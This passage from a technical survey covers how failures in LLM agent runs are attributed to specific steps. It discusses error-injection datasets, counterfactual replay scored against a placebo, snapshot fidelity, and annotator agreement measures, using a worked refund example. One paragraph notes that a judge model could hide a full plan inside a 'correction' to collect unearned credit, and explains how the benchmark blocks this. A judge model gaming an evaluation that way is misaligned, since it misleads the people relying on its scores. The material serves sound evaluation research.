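Two earlier datasets handle the steps before the error differently. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used injection to produce some of its more than 2,000 labelled runs. Its program picks random steps in a successful run, corrupts the action at one step at a time, and keeps the first version that fails. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produced 9,533 runs with a model that either alters what an agent reads before it acts or replaces the agent's answer with a faulty one. The model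 follows a plan that lists agents and error types, so the labels give only those, and a team can't use them to measure step accuracy.

*Who&When Pro* objects that both sets regenerate whole runs, so the steps before the error may differ from those in the original successful run. An agent samples its words again on each run, so a regenerated step 2 could contain a mistake that the original didn't. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, by Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp, points out that nobody has reported how often this happens. As described in its paper, AgenTracer re-simulates only the steps after the changed action, so the objection must concern how the system runs in practice. Aegis tries to prevent drift by running its agents with a fixed random seed and at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most likely word. This helps only partly,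 because hosted models give varying answers even at temperature 0, as *Causal Agent Replay* explains. Rounding errors in their arithmetic depend on how the provider batches requests.

The agent may also fail by chance after the injection, which makes a harmless error look like the cause. Suppose a team injects 100 errors, of which 50 always ruin the run and 50 are harmless, and the agent fails 20% of its continuations anyway. If the team labels the injected error as the cause of every failed run, it gets 50 correct labels and about 10 wrong ones, so about one label in six is wrong. The team can reduce this problem by continuing several times from the same point without the error and dropping the run if the agent often fails. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving the software around coding agents, includes a smaller version of this check. It replays the unmodified run once and injects a fault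 only if the task still succeeds.

Injection does not guarantee a single right answer either. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some *Who&When Pro* runs have several acceptable answers. The injected errors are also limited to those the developers thought of, in proportions they chose. These errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because judges already name the cause in nearly all of them. Cues left behind by the injection may be part of the reason, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove construction data that revealed the injected positions.

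Injection is particularly useful for faults outside the agent, which human annotators may struggle to recognise from the record. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects ten types of fault, such as corrupted tool output or a request sent to the wrong agent, mostly into tools and messages. The set holds 275 runs from five systems, and each faulty run has a fault-free counterpart with the same input. In the refund task, a corrupted search result that gave the old policy today's date would produce the same $40 payment as before, but a judge that still blamed the agent would be demonstrably wrong.

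### Changing one action in a failed run

Replay starts from a natural failure. ReplayRCA, the benchmark that Canale and Soulis built, uses it to score diagnosing judges without any labels:

1. The judge reads the failed run and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the environment to its state just before that step. It does this by re-executing the recorded actions from the beginning, and checks that every result matches the record byte for byte.
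3. The replacement action runs instead of the original. The agent sees the result and continues alone, with the same model and settings, until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. An automatic check compares the final state with the expected one. The software repeats the continuation five times and records the share of successes.
5. The software then does the same with the agent's original action at the same step. This is the placebo, which shows how often the agent would have recovered on a second attempt anyway.

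The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Here t is the chosen step, a_t is the agent's original action, a′ is the replacement action, k is the number of continuations (five), and Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The judge cannot send messages to the agent. The software discards free-text fields such as the reason for a refund and truncates other text, because otherwise a judge could hide a complete plan inside a "correction" and get credit for solving the task. This is stricter than the test of RootSE's human labels, in which annotators could rewrite the whole step.

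For the refund run, replay might give these figures:

| Step | Replacement action | Successes after the correction | Successes with the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Open the current policy | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
| 6 | Pay $20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +100 points |
| 8 | Check the amount before closing | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 points |

At step 3, the placebo opens the old policy again, but in one continuation the agent later notices the newer one. The correction opens the right policy, but the agent still pays the wrong amount once. At step 6, the correction makes the payment itself, so the result doesn't vary between continuations. A correction at step 8 comes too late because the money has already been paid.

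The earliest step with a positive repair is step 3, but the step with the largest repair is step 6. Annotators A and B disagreed over this same choice, and the measurements do not resolve it. To identify a decisive step from replay, a team still has to choose a rule with a threshold. Choosing the earliest step with a repair of at least 50 points gives step 3, while raising the threshold to 70 points gives step 6.

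Five continuations are also too few to judge a single step reliably. If the correction at step 3 made no difference, a gap as large as 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 would still occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). The evidence for step 6 is much stronger (p = 0.008). With 20 continuations on each side and the same success rates, the evidence for step 3 would also be strong (p < 0.001). Five can be enough for a benchmark, which averages over many runs, but a team that wants a label for each run needs more.

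### What ReplayRCA found

Canale and Soulis needed failures that the agent did not usually recover from. Small models made 792 attempts at generated back-office tasks, and 124 ended in a clean failure. The models tried each of those tasks twice more, and 78 failed at least two of the three attempts. Canale and Soulis then restarted each failed run five times at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and dropped it if more than one restart succeeded, which left 62 failures.

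Thirteen models diagnosed the failures. The best, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, had +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not a good basis for choosing a judge. Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting a difference of 10 points between two models takes about 84 failures, and a difference of 5 points about 337. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when it could reason for longer.

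The strongest evidence that the placebo is needed comes from a baseline that picks a step at random and repeats the agent's own action, without diagnosing anything. 27.7% of its continuations succeeded. Subtracting the placebo brought its score to −0.6 points, which is zero within sampling error. Without the subtraction, a judge that guessed would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The initial screening had not prevented this. The agents recovered in only 3.5% of restarts from their first irreversible action, but an agent that rarely recovers from one point may often recover from another.

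One of the 62 failures shows what this does to a diagnosis. An agent had worked through a customer's late deliveries, issued the last refund (€2.66) at step 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and closed the task at step 44. The automatic check found one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail. The thirteen judges gave three kinds of answer:

| Step | Replacement action | Judges | Successes after the correction | Successes with the placebo | Causal repair |
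|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 or +60 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different e-mail | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |

The judge that chose step 42 was only one step away from the majority's choice, but its correction introduced an irreversible mistake. The original refund of €2.66 was right, and the run had needed only a better e-mail. The placebo at step 42 succeeded three times out of five because it repeated the right refund and let the agent write the e-mail again. A benchmark that gave partial credit for close steps would have rewarded this judge.

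The item also shows that the exact step matters less when the correction is good. Looking up an order at step 34, nine steps before the e-mail, led to three successes out of five for two of the judges. Looking up a different order at the same step led to one success for the third judge.

Canale and Soulis then ranked the models by agreement with labels, using the step that the other models chose most often as the correct answer for each failure. GPT-6 Astra came first, agreeing on 87% of the failures, although it came eighth in causal repair. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43. Some of the mismatch is noise, since repair rankings from two random halves of the failures had an average correlation of only 0.47. The 0.43 correlation therefore doesn't prove that agreement and repair are different skills, but it gives little support for using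 agreement between models as a stand-in for repair.

A judge's individual diagnoses are less stable than its average score. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, its overall score changed by only 3.5 points, but it chose a different step in 26% of the failures, and its causal repair on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. Anyone who uses replay to approve an individual diagnosis should therefore replay that diagnosis rather than rely on the judge's average score.

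### Other ways to score a replay

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step with three proposed corrections. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the maximum of the three outcomes, not their average, with no placebo subtracted.

Taking the maximum makes lucky recoveries more likely to count. Steps 4 and 5 of the refund run are harmless checks, but suppose that, whatever the correction says, the agent notices the current policy and succeeds in 20% of continuations from there. The chance that at least one of three continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so each harmless step would receive a responsibility score of 1 about half the time. These scores are safer when the rest of the run is deterministic, such as when a computer re-executes a program.

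CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but only the 201 repairs on programming tasks came from re-running the agent. For the other 354, on arithmetic, web-search and medical-browsing tasks, a model predicted what would have happened after the correction. These repairs may be right, but they still depend on a model's judgment, which re-running the agent was supposed to replace.

AgenTracer is more exposed to luck when it labels natural failures. A model given the correct solution proposes a small correction at step 1, and the system runs the task to the end. If the run fails, the system tries step 2, and so on. The first step whose correction succeeds becomes the label. Each step gets one continuation, and there is no placebo. If the true decisive step is the tenth and the agent recovers by itself 20% of the time from each earlier step, the search stops too early with probability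 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. Many agents recover less often, but lucky recoveries always push the label toward the start of the run. *VERSE* counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which would cut the rate of lucky successes at each step in this example from 20% to 4%.

*Causal Agent Replay* has the agent decide a step again instead of correcting it, so no one has to write a correction. But deciding step 1 again also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step appears to have an effect. The method therefore selects the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which is the last point at which deciding again might make the run succeed.

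That choice depends on how many continuations a team can run. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 60% of continuations from just before step 3 and 20% of those from just before step 6. With five continuations from each point, one success at step 6 is too few to distinguish from zero, so the method picks step 3. With 20, four successes are enough, and it picks step 6. If the agent opened the old policy every time, re-running step 3 would change nothing, and the method would miss a systematic mistake that correcting the step would expose.

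*Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value, described earlier, to divide responsibility among errors that cause a failure only in combination. In its synthetic test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. Testing one step at a time is misleading because each of the two looks fully responsible if the other stays wrong, but nearly irrelevant if the other is free to change. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the third, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

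Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure the agent's chance of success after every part of the run. Write V(t) for the share of continuations that succeed when the agent resumes after step t with its original history. The loss at step t is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the decisive step, in their definition, is the one with the largest loss. V(t) is also what a placebo at step t estimates, so the refund figures carry over. If V falls from 60% to 20% at step 3 and from 20% to zero at step 6, the losses are 40 and 20 points. Step 3 then bears two thirds of the blame and step 6 one third. The largest loss is at step 3 although the largest repair is at step 6, because by step 6 the agent had little left to lose while a correction still had everything to gain.

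Shen and colleagues measured these curves for 47 failed coding runs and compared them with the "first mistakes" that four judges had named. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps the judges named (66%), and only 7 of the named steps were decisive. A human annotator's labels did no better on a small sample, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. With 16 continuations on each side of a label, the standard error is as high as 18 points, so some of these steps probably did modest damage, but a 40-point loss would rarely have gone undetected.

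The curves took 331 continuations per run, compared with ten for one diagnosis in ReplayRCA. Labeling runs this way takes a lot of compute, so it makes more sense for a small reference set that a team will use many times.

### What a successful repair leaves open

Causal repair measures whether an action helps, but an action can help without fixing the cause of the failure. Paying $20 at step 6 makes the refund run succeed, but the agent still has the wrong policy open. A developer who learned only about step 6 might add a check on payment amounts, which would catch this mistake but leave the agent quoting the old policy to customers who ask about it. Canale and Soulis suggest combining replay with cause labels on the same runs.

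A failed repair is just as ambiguous, because the step may have been harmless or the judge may have found the right step but proposed a bad correction. For example, a judge that correctly blames step 3 but has the agent open the returns handbook would score near zero. Testing two or three corrections per step reduces this risk, provided the team calculates a separate placebo-adjusted average for each and doesn't simply keep the best.

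Some failures cannot be repaired with a single correction. Of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, 5 were not repaired by any model, and Canale and Soulis attribute such cases partly to several independent mistakes in one run. Shen and colleagues distinguish cliffs, where one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, from erosion, where the loss is spread out. Their judges named 162 steps, of which 109 were in erosion runs. Asking a judge for the decisive step in an erosion run makes it choose one step when the data do not support that choice.

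Replay can also show whether success was still possible in principle. Naagarajan and Streif do this in SILENT-Bench, their set of customer-service runs. They find the point of no return described earlier by trying the known correct actions after each change the agent made to the database. The test doesn't re-run the agent, so it takes little compute and its result doesn't depend on chance.

Only 66 of the 596 failures in SILENT-Bench have a step after which even a perfect agent could not have succeeded. Shen and colleagues found a point of no return in all 47 of their runs, but they define it as the point from which the agent's own chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence. The results are compatible because a perfect agent could usually still have succeeded when the actual agent was unlikely to. SILENT-Bench's definition is more useful for identifying actions that do lasting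 damage, and the one based on the agent's own chances is more useful for deciding when to restart it.

Replay also works best on failures that happen reliably, and better agents have fewer of them. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts it produced 3 systematic failures, but none was usable because the agent recovered from each at least 60% of the time when restarted. If an agent fails rarely and unpredictably, a team will need many more attempts to fill a test set, and the question of what caused a particular failure may often have no stable answer.

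### Whether the restored state is the original one

A replay is only informative about the original run if the restored environment behaves like the original. A restored environment can look identical and still behave differently. For example, programs usually draw random numbers from a fixed sequence, and if the snapshot omits the current position in that sequence, later draws will differ.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored them as byte-identical copies, and compared the continuations with the live run. The restored run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies of the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position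 in the random sequence removed every difference.

The final grade did not change in any of these tests, which used a fixed script in place of a model. They therefore show that snapshots can be wrong without anyone noticing, but not that wrong snapshots lead to wrong diagnoses. In causal repair, the correction and the placebo start from the same restored state, so the comparison between them remains fair even if that state is wrong. But the result may not apply to the run that actually failed.

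Comparing printed outputs can make a replay look less faithful than it is. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the recorded settings, 42 passed a strict test that compared printed outputs, database changes and the final verdict. When Liu and Lu reset the random generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the difference was cosmetic, because 25 of the 29 runs that failed with the recorded settings had first diverged in the printed expiry times of login tokens. When the test ignored printed outputs, 66 runs passed with the recorded settings and 70 passed with the resets.

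Two versions of a run can also differ in ways that the checks miss. Liu and Lu describe a run that passed every check under both settings. After each version, they ran the same short program, which logged out of the session and tried to add a playlist with an earlier login token. This worked after one version but not the other. Where it failed, the earlier token was identical to the session's current one, so logging out had cancelled both. Comparing the databases would not have revealed this, because the list of cancelled tokens was stored elsewhere.

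Discarding runs that don't replay exactly keeps the labels clean but changes which failures the set represents. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of 94 coding runs and dropped the other 24, mainly because those runs printed values that change between executions. In AppWorld, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strict test under the recorded settings, compared with 1 of 30 runs with repeated logins. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed. A set built from the remaining runs would contain only the simpler tasks, and a judge's step accuracy on it might not predict its accuracy on complicated ones. A team should report how many runs it dropped and compare their length and number of tools with those of the runs it kept.

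### When the environment cannot be restored

Many production agents act on systems that nobody can rewind, such as live websites, customers' inboxes and payment providers. A team can often still rebuild the run from its log. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes SymTrace, a system that records the results of every model and tool call. On replay, SymTrace feeds these results back until it reaches the chosen step, makes the change there, and then lets the agents run live.

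This works well for the refund run's step 3, because steps 1 and 2 only looked things up. But after the change the agent will try to pay, and if its tools are still connected to the real payment system, it will pay the customer again in each of the five continuations. The team has to connect a test copy of that system before the live part begins. For a replay from step 7, the copy must also contain the $40 payment, or it won't match the agent's history. Websites are harder to copy, since a page may have changed since the original run. The placebo, which repeats the original action, helps to detect this. If it now succeeds most of the time, the environment may have changed in the agent's favour.

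When even a test copy is impossible, a model can predict what the correction would have led to, as CausalFlow does for three of its four benchmarks. A team should label these predictions in the data and keep them separate from executed results. To estimate how far to trust them, the team can predict outcomes for runs it can replay, then replay those runs and count the matches.

A team can also rebuild some of its agent's tasks in a test environment where replay is possible, inject errors and replay natural failures there, and use expert labels for the production runs. If a judge does well in the test environment but disagrees with the experts on production runs, the team should look first at how the two sets of failures differ. It can also make future failures easier to replay by logging every tool result, the clock, the login tokens in use and the state of each random number generator.

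## Measuring disagreement between annotators over causes

Experts who read the same failed run often name different causes, even after careful training. The more they disagree, the less a team can conclude from a judge's score against their labels. How the team should respond depends on why the experts disagree, because better instructions fix some disagreements and others are worth keeping.

### Agreement beyond chance

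Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators who independently blame the agent in 95% of runs, chosen at random, will agree on about 90% of runs without reading any of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels to runs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

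Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, provide a striking case. They had two models read 360 records of simulated robot teams deciding whether an action was safe, and label what went wrong. One label, "wrong reasoning", meant that the team had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. The models agreed on this label in 80% of runs, yet kappa was only 0.17. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

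p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.80 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.76

so the models did only four points better than chance. If both used the label equally often, each applied it to about 14% of runs, and 100 runs would look like this:

| | Second model: wrong reasoning | Second model: no wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **First model: wrong reasoning** | 4 | 10 |
| **First model: no wrong reasoning** | 10 | 76 |

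Twenty-four runs received the label from at least one model, but only 4 received it from both, and chance alone would produce 2. If a developer used either model to find cases of wrong reasoning, the other model would not have applied the label to most of them.

Two people also labelled 12 of the runs. Their raw agreement on "wrong reasoning" was lower, at 75%, but their kappa was higher, at 0.50, because their chance agreement was only 50%. Twelve runs are too few to conclude that people do better, because the 95% interval for their kappa extends from about 0 to 1.

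Three other labels in the study all had raw agreement of 93% between the models, but their kappas were 0.78, 0.60 and 0.41. Kappa can also be undefined. Neither person ever applied the label for decisions driven by a hallucination, so their raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero. A team should therefore publish how often each annotator used each label alongside raw agreement and kappa.

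### Steps, sets and categories

Kappa suits a short list of categories that mean the same thing in every run. If annotators can assign several categories to one run, each category becomes a separate yes-or-no question with its own kappa. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for security holes, needs this approach. Its annotators can assign several of nine root causes to a run because breakdowns may interact. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that handles more than two annotators and missing labels. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

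Step 3 of one run has nothing to do with step 3 of another, so step numbers are not categories shared across runs. The clearest measure of agreement on them is the share of runs in which two annotators name exactly the same step, reported next to the chance of picking the same step at random. That chance is 12.5% in an eight-step run and 2% in a 50-step run.

Some studies also count near misses as agreement. This is reasonable when annotators agree on the mistake but one labels the plan and the other labels the action that carried it out. But allowing near misses raises chance agreement, especially in short runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their model's fault origins with the human labels in Who&When, and the two were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. That three-step window covers a third of a typical shorter run (median 9 steps) but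 9% of a typical longer one (median 33). Correcting for chance as kappa does gives about 0.49 and 0.40, which removes more than half of the gap. Near misses can also differ in their effects. In the replayed e-mail failure, a correction one step before the best one made the outcome worse.

When annotators can mark several steps, a natural measure of agreement between two of them is overlap, the number of steps both marked divided by the number at least one marked. Suppose the three annotators of the refund run now mark every faulty step. A marks steps 3, 6 and 8. B marks only 6, reasoning that opening an old document does no harm until the agent acts on it. C marks 6 and 8, reasoning that an agent may read any document as long as it checks its work. The overlap is 1/3 for A and B, 2/3 for A and C, and 1/2 for B and C.

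### Coarse questions and fine ones

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, asked the same annotators about agents and about steps, in a set of 220 failures called TraceElephant. Agreement was higher on agents. Other studies suggest a similar pattern:

| Question for the annotators | Study | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent or the task at fault? | Hu and colleagues | κ = 0.929 in one version, above 0.84 in another |
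| Which agent is responsible? | Chen and colleagues | α = 0.72 |
| At which step did failure become inevitable? | Chen and colleagues | α = 0.64 |
| Which step of a coding run is the earliest decisive one? | Wang, Xie and Huo | κ = 0.78 |
| Which steps are faulty? | In and colleagues | All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |

Finer questions are probably harder to agree on, but most of these figures are not comparable. The 0.78 comes from RootSE, whose strict selection had already removed the runs most likely to cause disagreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators used a different definition of the decisive step. If an agent assigned to check an earlier agent's work misses the mistake, they blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. They therefore have to decide what each agent's job was as well as what it did wrong.

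The fairest comparison is between Chen and colleagues' own two figures, but it isn't clear how many runs they cover, because alpha needs at least two independent labels for the same run and their protocol divides the runs among the three annotators in the first round.

A judge's agreement with people is only comparable with people's agreement on the same runs, so the two figures from Hu and colleagues can't be compared directly. The human figure of "above 0.84" covers two benchmarks, while the 0.83 for their judge, AutoTriage, comes from only one of them. The version of the paper that gives the 0.84 also reports that the judge reached 90% of human agreement, which fits a human kappa of about 0.93 on that benchmark, well above the judge's 0.83.

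### What MP-Bench measured

MP-Bench (In et al.) gives the most detailed picture of disagreement. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were chosen by all three experts, 27.8% by exactly two, and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that attribution depends heavily on the analyst's perspective.

The 16.2% figure understates agreement between pairs of experts because it counts only the steps that all three marked. Two experts marked another 27.8% of the marked steps, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%, which gives about 160 marks per 100 marked steps (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1). If one expert marked a step, the chance that another expert, picked at random, had also marked it was about 48%. Kappa also depends on how many steps nobody marked. It would be about 0.4 if the experts between them marked a quarter of all steps, and about 0.3 if they marked half. Both values are low but well above chance.

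The counting method may also exaggerate disagreement. Under the guideline, annotators must mark every occurrence of a repeated failure. If an agent tries the same dead link ten times and one expert thinks retrying was reasonable, a single difference of opinion produces ten disputed steps. Counting disagreements per run would show how much this matters.

To score judges, In and colleagues rank the steps in each run by the number of experts who marked them. They ask a model three times to list all errors, rank its steps by how many of its answers include them, and compare the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from search engines. In its usual form,

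DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1)

where g_i is the value of the step that the judge ranks in position i. Dividing by the DCG of the ideal ranking gives nDCG, which is 1 when the judge's order is perfect. With linear gain, a step's value is the number of experts who marked it. Exponential gain uses 2 to the power of that number, minus 1, which gives more weight to steps that everyone marked.

In the refund run, step 6 has three marks, step 8 has two and step 3 has one. The ideal ranking is therefore 6, 8, 3, with a linear DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. Four judges would score as follows:

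| Judge's ranking | nDCG, linear gain | nDCG, exponential gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 6, 8 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 6 only | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 3 only | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The judge that names only step 3 finds the decisive step but gets the lowest score, because the metric is based on finding what most experts consider wrong. An obvious late mistake can get more votes than the less noticeable early one that led to it.

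On this metric, models did far better than random rankings. The table shows nDCG over the top five steps, with exponential gain:

| Judge | Hand-built system, 33 steps on average | Automatically assembled teams, 8 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
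| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

In and colleagues infer that models looked weak on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one step per run, not because they are bad at attribution. Their results do not isolate this explanation, because they changed the question as well as the scoring. Their prompt asks for every error, while the Who&When prompt asks for the decisive one, and a model may be good at finding errors but poor at telling which one was decisive. Scoring the same answers both ways, on runs with both kinds of label, would separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the question.

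They also suggest that repeated sampling works because it brings out different perspectives, but the evidence for this is weak. At temperature 0, where a model's answers hardly vary, GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 across all runs, the same as at temperature 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 instead of 0.592. Only Qwen3-8B's score fell much, from 0.455 to 0.389. Most of the score therefore seems to come from what a model finds in a single reading.

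Three different models asked once each scored up to 0.50 on the hand-built system and 0.82 on the assembled teams, compared with 0.44 and 0.79 for the best single model asked three times. The gain may arise because the models' diagnoses complement each other, as In and colleagues believe, but it would also appear if there were one right answer and each model made different random mistakes.

### One cause or several

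Researchers who look for a single decisive step have a good argument. Once a correct action is defined, whether correcting a step would have saved the run is a matter of fact, apart from the agent's random variation. By that standard, C's choice of step 8 in the refund run was a mistake. Two RootSE annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 before any discussion, which suggests that careful people can usually find the decisive step, and the successful replays described earlier support their labels.

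The argument that a failure can have several valid attributions starts from the condition about correct actions. In the web-or-code example, the two analysts disagree about what the agent should have done, and no replay can settle that. Both approaches might even have worked. The rule for choosing among qualifying steps is also partly a convention. *DeFA*, which returns a single step, asks a model which step most directly explains the failure rather than simply taking the earliest one that qualifies. On the refund run, that step could well be the payment.

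Neither side's data refutes the other. MP-Bench's experts never had to name a decisive step, so their disagreement doesn't show that people can't find one. The agreement in RootSE doesn't show that most failures have only one cause, because RootSE excluded many of the runs where several were likely. Most plausibly, a clear definition settles many disputes, but some remain because competent people have different standards for the agent's conduct.

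MP-Bench's marks reflect how strict each annotator is as well as those standards. Suppose the strictest of three experts marks 100 steps, the second marks 44 of those, and the most lenient marks 16 of the 44. Then all three mark 16% of the marked steps, exactly two mark 28%, and only one marks 56%, which almost exactly matches MP-Bench's figures. Yet the experts could all agree on the decisive step and differ only in how small a mistake they mark. Real experts are unlikely to differ this neatly, but we can't rule out this explanation from the published shares alone.

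A team can test whether two annotators differ only in strictness by dividing the number of steps both marked by the number marked by the annotator who marked fewer. If the strict annotator marked every step that the lenient one did, the result is 1, however many more the strict one marked. On the refund run it is 1 for every pair, although the ordinary overlap is as low as 1/3. A low value means that each annotator saw faults the other did not, which strictness alone can't explain. Asking everyone to also flag one decisive step would then show whether they disagree about the cause or only about the other errors.

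### Finding out why annotators disagree

A team can learn a good deal by taking a few dozen disputed runs and removing one possible reason for disagreement at a time:

| Reason | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show each annotator the evidence that the other cited, without the label, and let them revise | Correct the label |
| Missing information | Add the prompts, tool results and agent roles that the record left out | Log more, or label the run as undecidable |
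| Unclear definition | Ask which question each annotator was answering | Rewrite the guideline and test it on new runs |
| Different standards | Compare the ideal actions that the annotators wrote down | Ask whoever owns the agent to set a standard, or keep both labels |

Hiding the label in the check for slips matters because annotators may otherwise give in to a confident colleague.

Annotators may often disagree because the records are missing information. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the records contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. In one case, they recovered the inputs by running the original system again, which largely resolved the ambiguity about which step was responsible. They did not measure whether human agreement improves with fuller records, but their judges did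 better with them. A judge that read the whole run at once identified the correct step 28% of the time with the complete record and 18% without the inputs. Its accuracy on the responsible agent fell less, from 62% to 54%. Annotators with partial records may therefore still agree on the agent when they are guessing at the step.

Problems with the definition usually appear in a pilot. Wang, Wen and colleagues tried their protocol on 20 runs and found 14 points where its vocabulary did not fit. In some runs, for example, the final answer was correct but the process had failed. For *From Assistant to Agent*, two annotators independently coded 60 runs, compared their results and redrew the boundaries of overlapping categories before labelling the full set. A team that does this should measure agreement again on runs the annotators have not discussed, because they will remember their decisions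 about the old ones.

The disagreements that remain after all this are mostly about standards. Some are for the company to decide. For example, C may believe that an agent should verify an amount before paying it. If the company makes that a rule, the agent broke it at step 6, and annotators can label the breach consistently. If the company has no view on whether an agent should search the web or write code, both labels should stay.

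### Settling, sharing or ranking

Teams have three main options for storing a disagreement. They can adjudicate, which means agreeing on one label. They can keep label shares, the fraction of annotators who chose each step. Or they can rank steps by consensus, as MP-Bench does. For the refund run, the first two options use the single causes that the annotators named (A chose step 3, B step 6 and C step 8), and the ranking uses all their marks. A judge that names only one step would receive the following credit:

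| What the team stores | Judge names 3 | Judge names 6 | Judge names 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicated decisive step: 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label shares: one third each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Consensus ranking: 6, 8, 3 (nDCG, linear gain) | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Adjudication is the right choice if the team wants to know where a single correction would have saved the run, because that definition of the cause rules out B's and C's answers. It is a poor choice when the annotators have different standards, because the stored label shows only whose standard won.

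Label shares preserve the division of opinion, but they give every opinion equal weight. C's answer gets a third of the credit even though correcting step 8 could not have helped. A team should therefore correct slips and misread definitions before calculating shares. Shares from three people are also very imprecise for a single run. If one annotator out of three chooses a step, the 95% interval for the share of all such experts who would choose it is 6% to 79%. Shares are more informative in averages over many runs, and they become important when a judge states its confidence, because 50% confidence may be appropriate when experts are divided.

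A consensus ranking helps a developer who plans to read several faulty steps and wants to start with the least controversial. To help the developer choose what to repair, the ranking also needs a separate flag for the decisive step, which comes last on this run.

### How high a judge can score

Disagreement between annotators limits a judge's measured accuracy, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which the annotators agree. Suppose each run has one right step, and each annotator finds it with probability a. If annotators err independently and rarely choose the same wrong step, two of them agree in about a² of the runs. In RootSE, chance agreement on steps should be small, so a kappa of 0.78 implies raw agreement of perhaps 79%. Each annotator would then be right about 89% of the time, since 0.89² is 0.79. A perfect judge would therefore match a single annotator's labels in about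 89% of runs, compared with 79% for two annotators.

Under the same assumptions, a judge that is right in a share s of runs scores about s × a. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% would score 53%, and a real difference of 10 points between two judges would shrink to 9. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly a quarter more runs. Adjudication reduces this loss by making the labels more accurate. But mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators raise the measured score, as with the labels that models voted on.

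If the experts have different standards, even a perfect judge that names one step per run cannot match all of them when they disagree. It can match the most experts by choosing the most common answer on each run. Suppose three experts all agree on 50 runs out of 100, split two to one on 30, and all differ on 20. A judge that picks the majority answer, or any one expert's answer when all three differ, matches a randomly chosen expert on an average of 50 + 30 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3 runs, or about 77%.

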